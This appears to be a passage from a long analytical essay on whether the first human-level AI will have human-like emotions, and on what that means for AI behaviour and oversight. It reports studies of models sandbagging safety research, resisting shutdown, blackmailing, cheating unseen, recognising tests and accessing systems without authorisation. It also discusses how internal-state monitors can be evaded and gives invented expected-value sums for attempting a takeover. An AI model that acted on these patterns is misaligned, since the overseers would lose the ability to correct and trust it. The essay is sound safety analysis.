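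OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) is harder to classify. The company found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. This can look like an employee quietly putting less effort into a project they disapprove of. But the gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The doubts might have reduced the model's effort, or training might have taught it to do less on such tasks, with the doubts present but not causing the drop. Even if the doubts were the cause, a model could act on a moral judgement without feeling anything like guilt or reluctance.

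Published episodes can't show how common such behaviour is, because people share the transcripts that startle them and forget the rest. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a week and berated itself in one out of every million, users would still see 100 cases a week, enough to give it a reputation for despair. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that when a model's outbursts stop after retraining, the state behind them is gone. The model may only have learned to hide it.

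### How alien are current models?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high scores. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith doubts that this describes current models, though he shares some of their worry. He wrote the essay shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, and it represents only his own views.

Carlsmith's case begins with the order in which a model learns things. Natural selection could not have given early humans a desire to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. A language model, however, picks up the concept of honesty during pretraining, before anyone trains it to be an honest assistant, so later training can build on a human concept it already has. Carlsmith accepts that a model can understand honesty without caring about it, but he thinks this early understanding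 makes human concepts more likely to shape its motives.

Carlsmith is also impressed by how well simple methods have worked. Developers trained models to behave decently in a limited range of situations, and the behaviour carried over fairly well to others. If the models' thinking were extremely alien, we would expect more surprises. He complains that pessimists treat an episode like Bing's as evidence that AI is hard to align, but don't treat the scarcity of such episodes as evidence that it is easy.

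He does not find the bad cases especially strange either. Models have deceived people and resisted shutdown, but mostly for reasons a person can follow, such as finishing a task, protecting a value they had learned or playing a character. He had not yet seen a worrying case of a model rebelling to pursue a bizarre long-term goal. Astra's poor work on safety research, which came to light later, fits this pattern because ethical doubt is an ordinary reason for reluctance.

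Carlsmith still has substantial doubts. Researchers who look inside models tend to report the patterns they can recognise, so their findings probably make the models look more human than they are. He thinks it quite plausible that if we fully understood how models make decisions, we would find very strange motives, and that more powerful systems will be just as strange or stranger. The transcripts from OpenAI and Apollo gave him a "fairly creepy" impression of an alien mind.

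He compares the situation to image recognition. A program may label ordinary photographs as people do and yet be fooled by an altered picture that would fool no person. Testing it on ordinary photographs doesn't reveal which pictures will fool it. Similarly, a model might react to insults, praise and failure much as a person would, but react in a way nobody expects to something no person has faced, such as meeting a thousand copies of itself.

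Carlsmith's measure of human-likeness also does not test for emotion. He asks whether good behaviour carries over to new situations as people would want it to. The first of the firm's two engineers, which recorded the date of its shutdown and went on drawing, would do very well by that measure without having any human-like emotion. Carlsmith's argument supports the view that human concepts guide what current models do, but it provides much less evidence about whether those models have anything like fear or boredom.

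Researchers could test more directly which influence is stronger by tracking a model's emotion vectors through a long course of reinforcement learning. They could repeat Sofroniew and colleagues' before-and-after comparison at many points, while increasing the amount of training on results tenfold or more, to see whether the vectors still responded to the same situations and affected behaviour in the same way. If the vectors steadily weakened, that would suggest that the human patterns are temporary. If the patterns survived, or grew stronger wherever they helped the model succeed, the first human-level AI would be more likely to have them.

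### What forecasters have been asked

No major survey seems to have asked experts what emotions, if any, the first human-level AI will have. The closest surveys asked about its resemblance to a brain, about brain emulation, or about consciousness.

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) asked people at a conference in Oxford, "How similar will the first human-level machine intelligence be to the human brain?" Of the 32 who answered, 8 chose "extremely close to biology", meaning a brain emulation, 12 chose "substantially inspired by biology" and 12 chose "completely artificial". With so few answers, this is statistically no different from an even split. The last option compared artificial and human brains to planes and birds, so it concerned how the machine would work. Someone who chose it could still have expected the machine to have human-like emotions.

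Since 2016, the forecasting site Metaculus has had a narrower question open, *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, on whether human brain emulation will be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence. The answer will be yes only if a lasting, sane emulation of a person arrives before any other system that equals people in most or all core mental abilities. If neither exists by 2060, the question will have no answer. In October 2025, when 434 people had made forecasts, Metaculus put the chance of a yes at 1.3%. That fits the slow progress on fly and mouse brains, but it doesn't show which of the other three routes is most likely to come first.

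For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in early 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only those that could fare about as well or as badly as a typical human. Participants judged which types of system could have experiences in principle. They then divided 100% probability among the types that might be the first digital mind and the possibility that there will never be one. The table gives the median answers.

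| Type of system | Could have experiences in principle | Will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Machine learning | 70% | 50% |
| Other, such as brain-inspired hardware | 85% | 10% |
| There will never be one | – | 20% |

Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey thought brain simulations were the best candidates for having experiences, but expected machine learning to produce the first digital mind, largely because it is receiving the most money and effort. Their average answers imply that, if a digital mind is ever created, there is about a 61% chance that the first will come from machine learning. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important.

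The first digital mind and the first human-level AI may also be different systems. Most participants thought a digital mind was unlikely to come before AGI (the median probability was 27.5%). They might therefore expect the first human-level AI to feel nothing, though it could still have functional emotions.

The machine learning category also included both language models and reinforcement-learning agents. Two participants could have agreed that machine learning would come first while one imagined a system trained mostly on human writing and the other a system that had learned almost everything by trial and error.

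## What each kind would mean for behaviour and oversight

Whichever route produces the first human-level AI, the people in charge will have to predict what it will do and correct it when it goes wrong. Suppose the bridge firm can choose among three systems that are equally good at engineering. The human-like system has fear, boredom, guilt, anger and sympathy that work much as a person's do. The calculating system has no emotions and takes whatever action it expects will get the most bridges designed. The performer writes as an emotional person would, but it is driven by a desire it acquired in training for high scores on the firm's automatic checks.

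Nobody has built any of the three kinds in pure form, so the table gives predictions from theory. The observations below it come from language models, which may combine features of all three.

| Situation | Human-like system | Calculating system | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm will switch it off on Friday | Is afraid, and pleads, bargains or comes to terms with it | Obstructs the firm if that gets more bridges designed | Pleads movingly, but acts only if its score is at stake |
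| It must do dull checking for weeks | Gets bored and careless, unless it takes pride in the work | Checks as carefully as its goal makes worthwhile | Sounds devoted and does enough to pass |
| It can cheat unseen | Feels tempted, and guilt often stops it | Cheats if a fake counts towards its goal | Cheats if it is unlikely to get caught |
| A user abuses it | Is hurt or angry, and may hold a grudge | Treats the insults as information about the user | Sounds hurt, and does whatever raises its score |

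### Shutdown without fear

Only the human-like system would fear being shut down on Friday, but the other two might also resist it. Omohundro (2008) explained why with a robot that cares only about playing good chess. It can't play chess once it is turned off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from doing that. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that takes time to achieve. In Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a lecture on the paper, the robot behaves "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

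Suppose the calculating system can finish two more designs by Friday and would finish another 40 if it kept running. If it spends half the week lobbying the managers, it will finish only one by Friday but have a 10% chance of staying on. Lobbying yields 1 + 0.1 × 40 = 5 designs on average, compared with 2 for working quietly, so it lobbies. But suppose its goal includes designs by any system, and the firm has a replacement that would finish 45 after Friday. Working quietly then leads to 47 designs, and lobbying to 1 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 45 = 45.5. The calculating system now hands over its files without complaint. (The numbers are invented.)

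Some philosophers think Omohundro's argument claims too much. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion pounds would help most people get what they want, but few try to make that much, because of the time and the risk of failure. Gallow calculates that if we knew nothing about an agent's desires and treated them as random, we should think it no more likely than not to choose what helps it survive. But random desires favour choices that protect the agent's present desires and leave it more choices later. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that a human override puts an agent at a disadvantage whatever its goal, replies that its argument needs only those two tendencies.

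Developers do not choose an AI's desires at random, though. A firm that buys a system for month-long projects will give it goals that a shutdown would interrupt, but it can also have the system trained to respect instructions. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may care about people's wishes as well as its task, so knowing that survival helps with one goal isn't enough to predict what the agent will do. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked.

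In experiments, some models have resisted shutdown, but how often they did so depended on their instructions. Thorstad describes one experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 still answered later problems between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then tested three leading models with clearer instructions. The resistance disappeared when the researchers explained how to shut down. It also disappeared when they gave as the reason for the shutdown that the developers would wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one.

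A frightened person would probably resist harder after hearing that reason. The models stopped resisting, which suggests that they had been trying to finish the task or had misunderstood their instructions. The calculating system also stops resisting when its replacement is better. Thorstad adds that this was a single task in which nobody was at risk of harm, so it is weak evidence about shutdown in a dangerous situation.

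In the blackmail trials, strengthening a "desperate" pattern made a Claude model more likely to threaten an executive, which looks more like how the human-like system would behave. But researchers designed the original scenario to be striking. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who said the aim was results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers. The trials show that such behaviour is possible, but they don't show that it is common.

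Human emotions don't rule out a calm handover either, since people often accept retirement, and sometimes death, when they trust others to carry on their work. The performer might plead movingly for its life but do nothing to resist, because a system whose only goal is a high score on its current task loses nothing if the firm switches it off afterwards.

### Weeks of dull checking

The firm next asks each system to check 40,000 bolts, of which about four are the wrong size. A person who has found nothing wrong for days starts to skim, and the human-like system probably would too, unless it kept thinking of the people who would use the bridge. The calculating system can't get bored, but it will check patiently only if that serves its goal. If its goal is to finish as many designs as possible, and nobody has told it that a wrong-sized bolt makes a design unfinished, it might skim from the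 first morning.

There is little direct evidence about boredom in language models. Sofroniew and colleagues observed something closer to the opposite. In transcripts from the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the "unsettled", "paranoid" and "hysterical" vectors became active when the model repeatedly checked its answers. In one transcript, it was counting words in an image and gave a final answer of 22, then an "absolutely final" answer of 22, and then decided to look again. A checker like that would be slow, but it would be less likely to miss a defect than a bored one.

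Weeks of monotony might not wear such a model down at all. If the firm gives it each batch of bolts in a new conversation, it won't remember the earlier batches.

### Cheating unseen

Suppose honest work passes the firm's automatic check 60% of the time, and a fake always passes unless someone catches it, in which case it scores nothing. The performer will cheat whenever the chance of getting caught is below 40%. Guilt would make cheating less rewarding even when nobody finds out. If it takes away half the value of a pass, faking is worth at most 50% of a pass, compared with an average of 60% for honest work, so the human-like system does honest work even with nobody watching.

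The calculating system's choice depends on its exact goal. If the goal is to produce bridges that stand up, a fake is useless. If the goal is only to produce approved drawings, the system will fake them whenever that is quicker and safe enough.

But guilt competes with other emotions. A person who is desperate to meet a deadline may cheat despite feeling guilty, or may come to believe that a shortcut isn't really cheating. In the steering experiments on Claude, more desperation led to more cheating, which fits the first possibility.

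A model may recognise a test, which makes it hard to observe what it does when it believes nobody is watching. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes how Anthropic looked for such recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, using a tool that translates the model's internal activity into English. In a blackmail scenario, the model refused and gave ethical reasons. It never mentioned a test, but the tool produced phrases such as "safety evaluation context". In ten of 16 evaluations, the tool detected recognition of a test more than 5% of the time, though in most of them the model seldom mentioned it. The model may still have refused for the ethical reasons it gave, but its refusal is weaker evidence of what it would do unobserved.

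Models sometimes behave better outside tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to "metagaming" (working out what an evaluation is designed to check) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The company found this somewhat surprising. A possible explanation is that the models sometimes misjudge what a test is for.

### A user who insults it

If a client calls the system worthless every day for a week, a human-like system might become curt, do worse work for that client, or try to placate the client by agreeing to an unsafe design. A calculating system has no pride to hurt, but it may conclude that this client rejects honest warnings and stop giving them. For the firm, the failure is the same whether a system withholds a warning because it is hurt or because it expects no benefit from giving it.

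Bing's chatbot threatened users, but the language models in the "pain" vector study never chose a harmful button after insults alone.

Anger can also be useful. When a user asked Claude to help increase engagement among young, poorer users with "high-spending behavior", the "angry" vector was active throughout the model's reasoning as it recognised the harm, according to Sofroniew and colleagues' summary. Anger likewise helps people refuse to take part in something wrong. A firm that removed every trace of anger from its model to protect abusive clients might also weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests.

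### Harm without malice

A system can be dangerous without hating anyone. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that ends up killing a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. Similarly, the calculating system might pour a bridge's foundations through a village's water supply because it has no reason to choose another site.

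Less extreme cases have already occurred. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after a set-up mistake gave them internet access. In a fourth, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. Anthropic blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither fault requires ill will. We would expect the willingness to do harm from the calculating system. Motivated reasoning is a familiar human failing, but a machine might do it without any emotion.

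A human-like system could also do harm out of malice. The emotions that make people apologise and help strangers come with others that make them envy colleagues, take revenge and want to be in charge. Such a system might feel too guilty to falsify a test but still sabotage a manager it resented for taking its project away.

Human ambition usually has limits, which may be reassuring. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that most people sometimes pursue money or other forms of power, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. One reason may be that people want many things at once, unlike the calculating system, which has only one value. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that competing values hold each other in check, because an extreme plan that serves one value conflicts with the others.

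But people also have few chances to seize that much power, and an AI might have more. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that we may often be able to predict little about an agent's behaviour from the usefulness of power, but can predict more when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. A million copies of the human-like system would also share one temperament, so if one copy were tempted by an opportunity, the rest might be too, whereas ambitious people usually run into others who want to stop them.

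### Which tools of oversight still work

Most of the habits people use to supervise each other assume a human mind. The table shows how well each habit would carry over to AI, and adds a tool that works only on machines.

| Tool | Human-like system | Calculating system | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining oneself in its place | Works fairly well | Misleads | Predicts its words but not its actions |
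| Reading distress or guilt in its words | Works unless it hides them | Finds nothing | Misleads |
| Appealing to its conscience | May work | Works only if its goal includes what is right | Produces agreeable words |
| Rewards and threats | Work, but can breed fear or resentment | Work if the firm can check and enforce them | Work on whatever the firm can score |
| Agreements | Loyalty helps to keep them | Hold while keeping them pays | Hold while keeping them pays |
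| Monitors of internal states | Can look for dangerous emotions | Must look for plans | Must look for the real drive |

A manager can guess how the human-like system will take bad news by asking how they would take it themselves. For the calculating system, the manager would do better to ask which action would get the most bridges designed, much as one would look for a chess program's strongest move. Sofroniew and colleagues think developers of current models should sometimes reason about them as they would about a person. They accept that treating a model as human can mislead, but argue that never doing so can make people miss important behaviour, since a word like "desperate" refers to a pattern they can measure and whose effects they can test.

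Reading a system's words is less reliable, because a system with human-like states may not show them. Claude, for example, sounded composed while it cheated. Punishing a model for showing distress may only teach it to hide the distress, so Anthropic's researchers recommend systems that express such states openly, and suggest training models to report emotional considerations in their reasoning where appropriate. They also warn that if developers suppressed all negative states, the model might fail to recognise situations that ought to worry it.

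Written reasoning is also becoming less informative about every kind of system. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can plan a fraud without writing anything down, its written reasoning won't reveal the plan, whether the motive is fear or calculation.

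Appealing to conscience only works on a system that has one. If a manager tells the calculating system that people could die, it learns what the manager cares about, which it can use to help or to manipulate. The human-like system might be moved, but a system that can refuse to do what it thinks is wrong won't always do what the firm wants. It might refuse work that its overseers think is right, or quietly do it badly. GPT-6 Astra may have quietly done some safety research badly because of ethical doubts.

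Threats can backfire on a human-like system. In the blackmail scenario, Claude's "desperate" vector spiked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained. An impossible deadline meant to improve an engineer's work might instead make the engineer hastier and less honest. The calculating system would not panic, but it would respond to a threat only to the extent that the firm could detect misconduct and carry out the threat. If the firm punishes each trick it discovers, training also favours tricks that go undetected.

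The firm could instead offer the performer 95% of the maximum score for any honest attempt, whether or not the design passed, and nothing if it caught the performer cheating. Honest work used to earn 60% on average, so cheating raised the expected score whenever the chance of getting caught was below 40%. Under the new terms, cheating raises it only if that chance is below 5%. But the performer might try less hard, so the firm would have to reserve the remaining 5% for good work.

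Such a deal depends on the performer wanting something the firm can easily give and believing that the firm will keep its word. It would not satisfy a system that secretly wanted control of the company. Loyalty might keep the human-like system to an agreement that no longer benefited it, as it does with some people, but if the system felt cheated, it might break an agreement that still benefited it.

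### Monitors that read internal states

A monitor can read a model's internal activity as it works instead of relying on its words. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using emotion vectors for this. If activation of the "desperate" or "angry" vector rose sharply, the firm could examine the output more closely, call in a person or try to calm the model. This has an advantage over a list of forbidden acts because desperation can arise in many situations, including ones nobody thought to list. In one coding session, for example, the "desperate" vector became active when Claude noticed that it was using up its token allowance.

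False alarms would be frequent. In 73% of the Qwen model's honest runs, for example, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' "going badly" vector rose as high as it did before cheating. Suppose that 5 runs in 100 involve cheating and an alarm set at that level catches them all. The alarm would also go off in about 69 of the 95 honest runs, so only about one alarm in 15 would be genuine. It could still help the firm decide which runs to check, but it wouldn't justify punishing the model.

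The monitor would also have to identify whose emotion it had detected. In the blackmail scenario, "desperate" first became active while Claude was reading an executive's pleading emails, and only later while it was planning its own reply. The performer would make this harder, because a system probably has to represent sadness to write a tearful apology well.

The calculating system could plan something terrible without setting off any alarms. Peiris raises a version of this worry about current models, since a monitor built from 171 emotions can't detect activity unrelated to any of them. Catching a cold-blooded plan requires a tool that doesn't start from a list of emotions. The one Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6 has one part that turns the model's internal activity into an English description and another that tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Developers train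 the two together to make the reconstruction as close as possible, so the description has to contain information about the activity. It might still leave out the detail that matters or give a plausible but false account.

Monitors based on such translations already run on Anthropic's systems, but Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Simpler detectors have been in use for longer. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* covers two systems, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that read a model's internal activity to spot users seeking help with weapons or cyberattacks. Neither is designed to detect misconduct by the model itself, which is harder because training might teach a model to evade the detector. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques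 could become less effective as AI develops.

For now, the firm would be unwise to rely on any monitor alone. It could also check the bolts a second time, limit what the system can reach and prevent it from controlling the off switch. These precautions don't depend on knowing which of the three systems the firm has bought.

### What people trust and what they may owe

Overseers' own emotions can affect how they check a system's work. A reviewer who reads a sincere-sounding apology may check the next drawing less carefully. That is reasonable if guilt makes the system more careful, but a system that only performs guilt would get the same leniency without being more careful. If reviewers' ratings also fed into its training, it would get better at apologising whether or not its engineering improved. Sofroniew and colleagues name misplaced trust and excessive attachment as the risks of attributing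 human emotions to AI.

The calculating system might report its mistakes promptly and accurately but strike people as cold because it never said sorry. A firm that judged character by tone would then trust the performer over the more honest system. Records of what each system did, especially when it could have gained by cheating, are a better guide to character.

If a system does feel something, its overseers may have duties towards it. The firm would then be subjecting someone to weeks of monotony, daily insults and staged threats of shutdown. None of the tools above can settle whether a system feels anything. The performer would complain most convincingly, while a human-like system that had learned to hide its distress might suffer unnoticed.

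The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, has proposed building systems to which nobody could owe anything. This "neutralization" would remove any grounds for claiming that an AI deserves rights. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, objects that it would make the systems less capable and less aligned, and would set AIs and people against each other. He would prefer not to build such systems, or to look for other designs.

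Some duties would be easy to meet even if they turned out to be unnecessary. The firm could let any of its systems end a conversation with an abusive client, and could stop staging shutdowns it didn't need for testing. Giving up the power to switch a system off would be far riskier, because the firm might be giving it up to the performer.

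## Whether to give AI human-like social feelings

The bridge firm had to work with whatever drives its systems already had. At the design stage, developers could try to give an AI something like human sympathy and pride, or try to make it follow instructions safely without either.

Byrnes describes two approaches. In "controlled AGI", developers pick a goal, such as designing a better solar cell without causing a disaster, and use the reward function and other tools to make the AI pursue it. In "social-instinct AGI", developers work out which innate drives lie behind human compassion and morality, edit them and build them into the AI. They might never know exactly what such an AI wants, so their confidence in it would have to come from understanding how its drives shape its goals.

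Byrnes wants researchers to work on both approaches. Nobody knows whether developers can give a powerful mind a goal of their choosing, and there is no natural example of this, whereas kind people exist. Developers could also combine the two approaches, for example by giving an AI that mainly follows instructions some sympathy as a safeguard for situations its instructions don't cover.

### Keeping compassion and leaving out cruelty

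*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) describes four social drives. They differ in whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | How the other person feels | How the other person feels about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you |
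| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

Byrnes thinks gloating and picking fights come from a different brain circuit than compassion for friends. If so, a designer could turn off the circuit for gloating and fighting and strengthen the one for compassion, perhaps beyond the human range. Byrnes would also leave out rage and the lust for power.

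He expects side effects, though he thinks designers might find ways around them. He also warns that some good and bad instincts may be impossible to separate. Approval Reward could be an example, because in his theory it leads people both to follow norms and to seek status. An engineer who wants colleagues' respect might check every bolt or take credit for someone else's design.

Sympathy on its own would make a dangerous AI. Suppose a system adds up how happy people are on a scale from 0 to 10. A new bridge would raise 1,000 commuters from 6 to 6.5, a gain of 500 points. Strapping 200 people to tables and giving them heroin would raise them from 6 to 10, a gain of 800. The system would choose the heroin even if all 200 objected. (The numbers are invented, but the heroin is Byrnes's example.)

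Approval Reward should help here. A system that wanted those 200 people to think well of it would have a reason to respect their refusal, and it might come to take pride in respecting people. But the system could also get approval by force. Byrnes imagines a superintelligent AI that brainwashes people into adoring it and then alters their brains so that they can adore it even more.

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether this danger is real, and presents his doubts as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist notes that when Byrnes feels tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines the shame of getting caught. A superintelligent AI could find lies that nobody would ever discover, so imagining getting caught wouldn't stop it. The optimist answers that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody can brainwash a cartoon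 character. The pessimist replies that people go wrong when they have no company or have unchecked power over others, so even pride may need occasional contact with someone who can object. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in the optimist's view, stayed sane and humble. This is weak evidence, since the optimist admits Lee's power wasn't absolute. The optimist also hopes designers could adjust a machine so that it didn't need such contact.

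The AI would also have to feel sympathy for the right beings. In Byrnes's theory, faces, voices and footsteps trigger sympathy. People reliably feel it for family members and not for bacteria, but they disagree about flies. An AI whose sympathy was too narrow might care as little about people as people do about bacteria, while one whose sympathy was too broad might divert resources from people to the welfare of teddy bears.

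Byrnes tentatively favours what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", an AI that takes pride in working out what is true and sharing it. He thinks some people develop this pride because they love a subject, not because they want to impress anyone, which might make it depend less on an audience. But he assumes in his notes that someone has already built a callous brain-like AI and wants to know how to fix it, and he thinks that situation would probably end in human extinction.

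### Why resembling people is not enough

Byrnes thinks the easy argument for social-instinct AI, that it will act like us because it is like us, works only if the AI falls within the human range in every respect. He is almost certain that none will. An AI probably wouldn't grow up with a human body in a human community, and its drives would be an imperfect copy of ours, since researchers might realistically hope to understand only the 20% of the brain's social circuitry that accounts for 80% of social behaviour.

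The AI might also be far more intelligent than any person, perhaps with ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain can hold. Byrnes doesn't know how that would affect its motives. He sees no obvious link between intelligence and goodness in people. The mathematician Emmy Noether and the physicist William Shockley were both brilliant, but Byrnes thinks Shockley was a bad person and Noether, as far as he can tell, a good one.

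Developers would therefore have to understand how drives and experience combine to produce human morality, then work out what different drives and experience would produce. Similarly, doctors can't assume that a medicine is safe for babies because it is safe for adults. They need to know how a baby's body will process it.

A loving upbringing wouldn't solve the problem by itself. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees affectionately at home, and some of those animals later mauled someone. Yudkowsky argues that children respond to kind parents because evolution built that response into them, and that a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips will keep that goal however lovingly people raise it. Designers would have to build in the response to kindness, and he thinks it would be easier to build in kindness directly.

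Even with the right drives, the effects of an upbringing might not last. Grown children who move to a distant city often drop habits their parents taught them, and a brain-like AI would also keep learning after it left its developers. Byrnes concludes that its drives and the real world would usually matter more than its childhood. Childhood still matters somewhat, as the effects of culture and severe neglect on people show. An AI's early desires could also have lasting effects if, before later experience changed them, it did something irreversible or rewrote itself to make them permanent.

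Byrnes thinks raising an AI in a loving family would probably work if the AI had the right social drives, but he doubts this approach would be practical. If the AI learned 1,000 times faster than a person, it could get 20 years of experience in about a week. Adding 5,000 hours of live conversation would take another 30 weeks, or three weeks if ten copies talked to ten people at once and pooled what they had learned. A less careful competitor could skip the conversations and finish first. He suggests the AI might learn mostly from sped-up videos of people instead.

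### A proposal that lost one of its authors

In 2017, David Jilk and colleagues made a similar proposal for AI that imitates the essential computations of human thought. They argued that people should reason about such an AI much as they would about a person. They suggested that social drives might be essential to its mental development and could also help make it friendly. Their plan was to install these drives first and then raise the AI in a loving family.

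Jilk still supports this approach. In a later essay, *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, he argues that no reward formula could capture human interests, and that an AI with a thoroughly human-like mind and a caring upbringing is much more likely to share them.

One of Jilk's co-authors has since called the 2017 framing inadequate, for two reasons. Human social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, so a human-like AI probably won't have them. Even people who have them behave well only within a particular kind of society, which an AI wouldn't be part of. The co-author points to slavery and genocide, in which many participants were not psychopaths. Some persuaded themselves that the victims weren't really human or had started the conflict. Others had doubts but went along because they feared for their families.

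The second reason is more serious because research might eventually solve the first problem. An AI would have no family to fear for, but it could still adopt beliefs because they are convenient. Anthropic has already reported motivated reasoning in Claude models.

### Hinton's "maternal instincts"

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants developers to give AI maternal instincts. He made the proposal at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). Hinton expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, so he doubts that people can stay safe by dominating it. He bases his proposal on a baby and its mother, the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He thinks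 most AIs with maternal instincts would choose to keep them, because they wouldn't want people to die.

Hinton was still promoting the idea in February 2026, according to TechCentral.ie (2026). He wants AI mothers rather than AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother".

According to TechCentral.ie, the philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal instincts are tied to chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms. A machine might still have a counterpart to them, since a functional emotion can run on different hardware. But the objection does expose a gap in Hinton's proposal, because he names an instinct without explaining what mechanism would produce it in a machine. Byrnes has spent years trying to work out such a mechanism and still has only a sketch.

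The comparison with a baby also has problems. A baby can get its mother to feed it, but she decides what it eats, when it sleeps and which of its wishes to ignore. Hinton's reason for expecting the maternal instinct to last also applies to a flawed version of it. If an AI cared for people but preferred them helpless, it would have the same motive to preserve that preference, and people without the power to fire it couldn't correct it either.

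### Carlsmith's case for tolerating alien motives

An AI that nobody can correct would need extremely good values. In his November 2025 essay, Carlsmith uses Yudkowsky's term "sovereign AI" for one that people would trust to shape the whole future without further human input. He accepts that even slightly wrong motives could be disastrous in this role, because an AI that pursues a goal to its limit may sacrifice anything the goal leaves out. For example, an AI that values only happiness might use heroin to produce it. Human-like motives with small flaws would also be dangerous in this role.

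Carlsmith doesn't want anyone to build a sovereign AI now, because even one with perfect values would probably take control of the world to do good. He wants developers to build something closer to a corrigible AI, which accepts correction and shutdown even though its motives are imperfect. Such an AI would follow instructions and refuse to "go rogue", which includes resisting shutdown and seizing power.

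He thinks this kind of AI can have fairly alien motives because its safety depends on rejecting certain actions, whatever outcome it prefers. An honest person who isn't trying to minimise their total number of lies may refuse to lie today even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later. Similarly, a corrigible AI would obey an instruction to shut down even though it could follow no more instructions afterwards.

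Wanting some power doesn't mean that an AI will try to seize it. Carlsmith says the decision also depends on how satisfied the AI is with what it can get by behaving well, how strongly it objects to going rogue, and how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt. Suppose it values behaving well at 10 and a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt would cost it 20, and its objection to trying counts for 15. If an attempt has a 5% chance of success, it is worth

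0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 20 − 15 = −29

so the AI behaves well. If the chance is 99%, the attempt is worth 83.8 and the AI makes it. Its objection would have to count for more than 88.8 to stop it. (These numbers are invented.) Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume that takeover would be very easy. He focuses on less capable AIs, whose options people can restrict and which could help with research on making later systems safe.

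Carlsmith also draws some comfort from his comparison with image recognition. An image classifier may recognize cats in new photographs reliably enough to be useful, even if altered pictures can fool it. Similarly, an AI might identify the actions that fit its instructions reliably enough, even if it uses strange methods to do so.

Suppose an AI cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout its training but differs in some other cases. Carlsmith argues that this difference would be catastrophic only if it arose in a situation where the AI could do great harm and led the AI to do it. Two honest people may also disagree about far-fetched cases without either being untrustworthy.

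A slightly wrong concept of a cat would matter more if the AI were trying to make the most cat-like picture possible, because the picture that best fitted its concept might not look like a cat at all. Carlsmith thinks a sovereign AI would be doing something similar with human values, while an AI that only has to recognise and reject rogue actions would be doing something more like labelling photographs.

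If he is right, a safe AI might not need sympathy or pride. Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further, arguing in an interview with Robert Wiblin that an AI should have no values of its own, defer entirely to its operators and be indifferent to shutdown. He fears that any other preference, even a good one, would become distorted as the AI improved itself. But such an AI would have no sympathy to make it hesitate if its operators ordered something cruel.

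### Ways round a rule

Carlsmith admits that strange motives would make an AI harder to predict in new situations. An AI that might destroy the world would also have to be far more reliable than an image classifier. If it were behaving well only to pass its tests, people could learn little from the tests about what it would do later. He thinks relying on AIs that have alien drives and are smarter than people might work, but he calls it extremely dangerous.

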